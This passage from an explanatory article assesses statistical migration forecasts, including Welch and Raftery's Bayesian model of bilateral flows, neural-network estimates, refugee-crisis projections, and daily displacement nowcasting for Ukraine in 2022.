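Each country has its own long-run level μ_i, but all countries share the same φ. A country with five observations provides only four pairs of successive rates, too few to estimate φ, but 200 such countries together provide 800.

The model then multiplies the rate by the country's population to get the number of people leaving, and divides them among the other 199 countries using shares that vary around a stable average. Suppose a country has 10 million people, 2 per cent usually leave in a five-year period, 4 per cent left in the last one, and φ is 0.5. The central forecast is that 2.8 per cent, or 283,000 people, will leave in the next period. If 60 per cent of those who leave usually go to one neighbour, the forecast for that route is 170,000. Everyone who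 leaves one country arrives in another, so net migration across the world sums to zero, which separate forecasts for each country would not guarantee.

The model also pools information across countries about the size of the shocks ε. If the true typical shock were 0.5, estimates from five observations would by chance fall below 0.25 in about 18 of the 200 countries, making their forecast ranges much too narrow. A common prior makes such low estimates unlikely.

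However, the model hardly pools the levels across routes. Its prior for how strongly a destination attracts people from a given country has a standard deviation of 10 on the log scale, while the typical change between periods is at most 1. By the formula above, the estimate for a route with five observations puts at least 99.8 per cent of the weight on that route's own data, unless the route has no recorded migrants.

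### The test on 2015 to 2020

Welch and Raftery fitted the model to the first five periods and forecast the sixth. They compared it with two simple rules and two gravity models, which predict flows from population, distance, shared language and similar features. The last four columns show how often the 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome.

| Method | Average error per route | Flows | Arrivals | Departures | Net migration |
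|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last flow | 1,000 | | | | |
| Average of past flows | 1,200 | | | | |
| Standard gravity model | 3,000 | 86% | 77% | 80% | 99% |
| Gravity model with a separate step for zeros | 10,000 | 90% | 66% | 65% | 48% |
| Welch and Raftery | 1,200 | 93% | 87% | 92% | 94% |

The abstract reports that the new model's error was 61 per cent lower than the standard gravity model's. But repeating the last flow gave a smaller average error than the new model, though its average percentage error was slightly larger (79 compared with 76 per cent).

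The model's main advantage is that it gives ranges, but the 93 per cent of flows that fell within them overstates how reliable they are. More than half of past flows are zero. If the same was true in 2015–2020, and every range on the routes with zero flow included zero, the ranges on the remaining routes contained at most 86 per cent of flows.

Arrivals fell outside the range in 26 of 200 countries, compared with 10 expected. One likely reason is that the model treats shocks in different countries of origin as independent, so they largely cancel when it adds up arrivals. But a more generous visa policy can raise arrivals from many countries at once, and correlated errors cancel much less, as with the experts' forecasts.

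Some of the largest errors were on the routes from Venezuela to Colombia, Syria to Turkey, and South Sudan to Uganda. The test covers only one five-year period, so even with 39,800 outcomes it doesn't show how well the model would forecast a different one.

### Do routes resemble each other?

A gravity model pools data from all routes completely, because it applies the same equation to every route without using that route's own history. Its error was three times that of a forecast that repeats the last flow. Routes with similar populations, distances and languages can evidently have very different flows.

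Gaskin and Abel tested a more flexible method, using neural networks trained on migrant numbers, Facebook data and official flows, with economic, demographic and cultural data as inputs. They divided the routes with flow data into five groups and predicted each group using networks trained on the other four. The correlation with the recorded flows was 0.94 on routes used for training and 0.73 on routes left out of training, so the share of variance explained fell from 88 to 53 per cent. The median error rose only from 63 to 67 per cent.

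These networks can roughly estimate the flow on a route with no records. But the test is easier than forecasting, because the networks used economic data from the years they predicted. When Gaskin and Abel removed the flows to and from Europe and New Zealand, about a fifth of the training data, the estimates for other regions stayed stable. This suggests that the European data do not distort those estimates, but it does not show that they are accurate. On about 85 per cent of routes, neither country reports a flow to check the estimates against.

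Conflict and refugee numbers had the least influence on the estimates. Gaskin and Abel think this is because they affect only a few routes. A forecaster who wants to learn how a war affects migration would do better to pool data from past refugee crises than from all routes.

### What later data show about 2020 to 2025

Checking Welch and Raftery's forecasts for 2020–2025 directly requires five-year estimates for the same period. The March 2025 version of Abel's *Bilateral international migration flow estimates* (2019), which uses the same approach, still ended with 2015–2020.

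Gaskin and Abel's yearly estimates run to 2023, when they put migration at about 35 million people, up from 13 million in 2000. The only sustained falls were in 2008–2009 and 2020. The share of the world's population migrating each year rose from 0.2 to 0.45 per cent. In Welch and Raftery's central forecast, the share migrating over five years rises only from 1.3 per cent in 2015–2020 to 1.5 per cent in 2040–2045.

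The yearly and five-year figures differ in level because only the yearly ones include people who leave and return within five years, so the difference in growth matters more. In *Annual global migration has nearly tripled since 2000*, a statement from the Austrian research institute IIASA, Abel says that five-year snapshots made the rate of migration look stable. If he is right, Welch and Raftery's model projects forward a stability that came partly from how the data were built.

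The five-year figure for 2020–2025 may show little of the pandemic's effect, because someone who postponed a move from 2020 to 2022 counts the same as someone who moved on time. According to UN figures reported by the Migration Policy Institute, the number of migrants worldwide grew by 10.4 per cent between 2020 and 2024. A five-year forecast could therefore look accurate despite missing both the collapse in migration and the rebound.

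### Borrowing from past refugee crises

Susmann and Raftery (2024), in *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations*, pool crises. They forecast how many refugees and asylum seekers from a country live abroad, as a share r of its total population including them. This is a stock, not a flow. An algorithm divides each country's record up to 2021 into crises, each with a growth phase, a peak and a decline. Within a phase, the expected yearly change is

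r_t − r_t−1 = ω r_t−1 (1 − r_t−1/λ)

The rate ω is positive before the peak and negative after it, and λ is a ceiling. Each crisis has its own values of ω and λ, drawn from distributions that all crises share. Early in a new crisis, the estimates of these values come almost entirely from past crises, and the crisis's own data gain influence with each additional year.

Forecasters also don't know when a growing crisis will peak. The model assumes that the lengths of growth phases follow an exponential distribution, so a crisis is no more likely to peak after ten years of growth than after one. If growth phases last eight years on average, each has about a 12 per cent chance of ending in any given year. The model adjusts these chances according to how large past crises were at their peak.

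The benchmark in the test was based on the UN's working assumption that two-thirds of refugees return within five years. Errors are in percentage points of the population.

| Forecast | Countries | Model's average error | Benchmark's average error | Inside model's 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead, five tests | 25–29 | 0.13–0.73 | 0.20–0.82 | 94% |
| 2011 to 2016 | 16 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 75% |
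| 2016 to 2021 | 22 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 82% |
| 2011 to 2021 | 13 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 77% |

The model clearly won at one year, although its ranges were too wide. At five and ten years the two were about equally accurate. The ranges then look reasonable, but with so few countries the test is weak. (For 2016 to 2021 the paper's text gives 77 per cent instead of 82, a difference of one country.)

The benchmark may also assume that refugees return home more slowly than the UN rule does. With a missing minus sign restored, its published formula leaves two-thirds of refugees abroad after five years, whereas the UN rule leaves one-third. The average errors suggest that the benchmark already predicted too few refugees, so the actual UN rule would probably have done worse.

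The test excluded countries where a new crisis began after the forecast date. Susmann and Raftery do not try to predict when crises will begin, so their method can help only once people have started to flee.

### Ukraine in 2022

Nearly 6 million refugees, about 13 per cent of a population of 46 million, left Ukraine within a few weeks of the Russian invasion on 24 February 2022, according to Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues in *Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data*. For the refugee share to rise from 0.1 to 13 per cent in a year, ω in Susmann and Raftery's equation would have to be about 130, compared with about 1 for a refugee population that doubles in a year. Past crises would have been a poor guide to the first months, even if the coming war had been built into the model.

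Singh, Donato and colleagues, in *Forced Migration from Ukraine*, studied daily departures to Poland, Hungary and Slovakia during the first six months. They used "organic" data, which people produce in daily life, including newspaper articles, Twitter posts and Google searches. They also used two databases of conflict and news events. From Twitter, for example, they counted Ukrainian phrases about leaving, explosions or food shortages. Their regression was

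E[ln y_t] = β z_t + d_t

where y_t is the number of people leaving on day t, d_t is an effect for the day of the week, and z_t is the average of a signal over a window reaching W days either side of day t + τ.

The result is a forecast only if that window lies entirely in the past. With τ = 0 and W = 3, the estimate for a Monday uses posts up to Thursday, so it can help explain Monday's departures afterwards but cannot forecast them.

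In the first phase of the crisis, the negative tone of news events and newspaper coverage of health were among the most useful signals. In the second phase, the previous week's average and searches about food shortages did well. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous week's average is a reasonable forecast once the initial surge has passed. It was little use when the war began, because the previous week had been peaceful. A regression also needs some days of data on departures before it can estimate β.

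The University of Notre Dame's *Social media sentiment can predict when people move during crises* describes a study of almost 2 million posts about Ukraine, Sudan and Venezuela. Whether posts were positive or negative predicted movement more reliably than specific emotions such as fear. This helps a forecaster choose a signal, but a β estimated in an earlier crisis may not apply to a new one, because the same change in tone need not mean the same number of refugees in each country. For countries with fewer border counts than Ukraine, Singh and colleagues recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool data across countries.

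Another approach is to simulate the decision to leave. *An agent-based framework to study forced migration* models how 46 million simulated Ukrainians respond to nearby conflict and produces daily estimates of how many leave. The model can forecast departures under a given scenario for the fighting, but someone still has to predict the fighting.

Destinations may be easier to predict than departures. *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people* (Minora, Bosco and colleagues, 2022) estimated where Ukrainians lived in the EU before the war, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with official figures. People often go where relatives already live, so such data could help predict how a known number of refugees would spread across countries, but it could not have shown in January 2022 that millions would leave.

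### When a shock reaches every route

Pooling can correct for a bad year on one route if other routes had a normal one. Suppose a route recorded 100,000 people a year for five years and 30,000 in the sixth, so its average is about 88,000. If similar routes stayed at 100,000 throughout, weighting their average and the route's own equally raises the forecast to 94,000. If the similar routes also fell to 30,000 in the sixth year, their average is also 88,000 and pooling doesn't change the forecast.

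More routes cannot solve this problem. Let v_c be the variance of the shock that all routes share in a period, and v_r the variance of each route's own shocks. With R routes and T periods, the variance of the overall average is

v_c / T + v_r / (R T)

Adding routes shrinks only the second term. With six periods, a typical common shock of 0.3 and a typical route-specific shock of 0.5, the standard error is 0.24 with one route and 0.12 with all 39,800, and it would still be 0.12 with twice as many.

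The pandemic came close to being such a shock. Chi and colleagues' Facebook estimates include a run of 15 countries, ordered by two-letter code, from Gabon to Croatia. Between 2019 and 2020, departures fell in 13 of them, and arrivals fell in 13 too. But departures fell by 66 per cent in Honduras and only 6 per cent in Britain, and they rose by 22 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. In 2021 departures from Honduras were back above their 2019 level, while those from Britain fell by another quarter.

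Forecasters can use these differences to study which countries react more strongly to a pandemic. But they have only one pandemic from which to estimate the average reaction, and no large group of unaffected routes from which to estimate what migration in 2020 would have been without it.

Welch and Raftery's model has no common shock. Adding one, as in Zens and Bijak's model of EU asylum applications, would give a more realistic range for the world total, but the forecaster would have to estimate the shock's size from six five-year periods.
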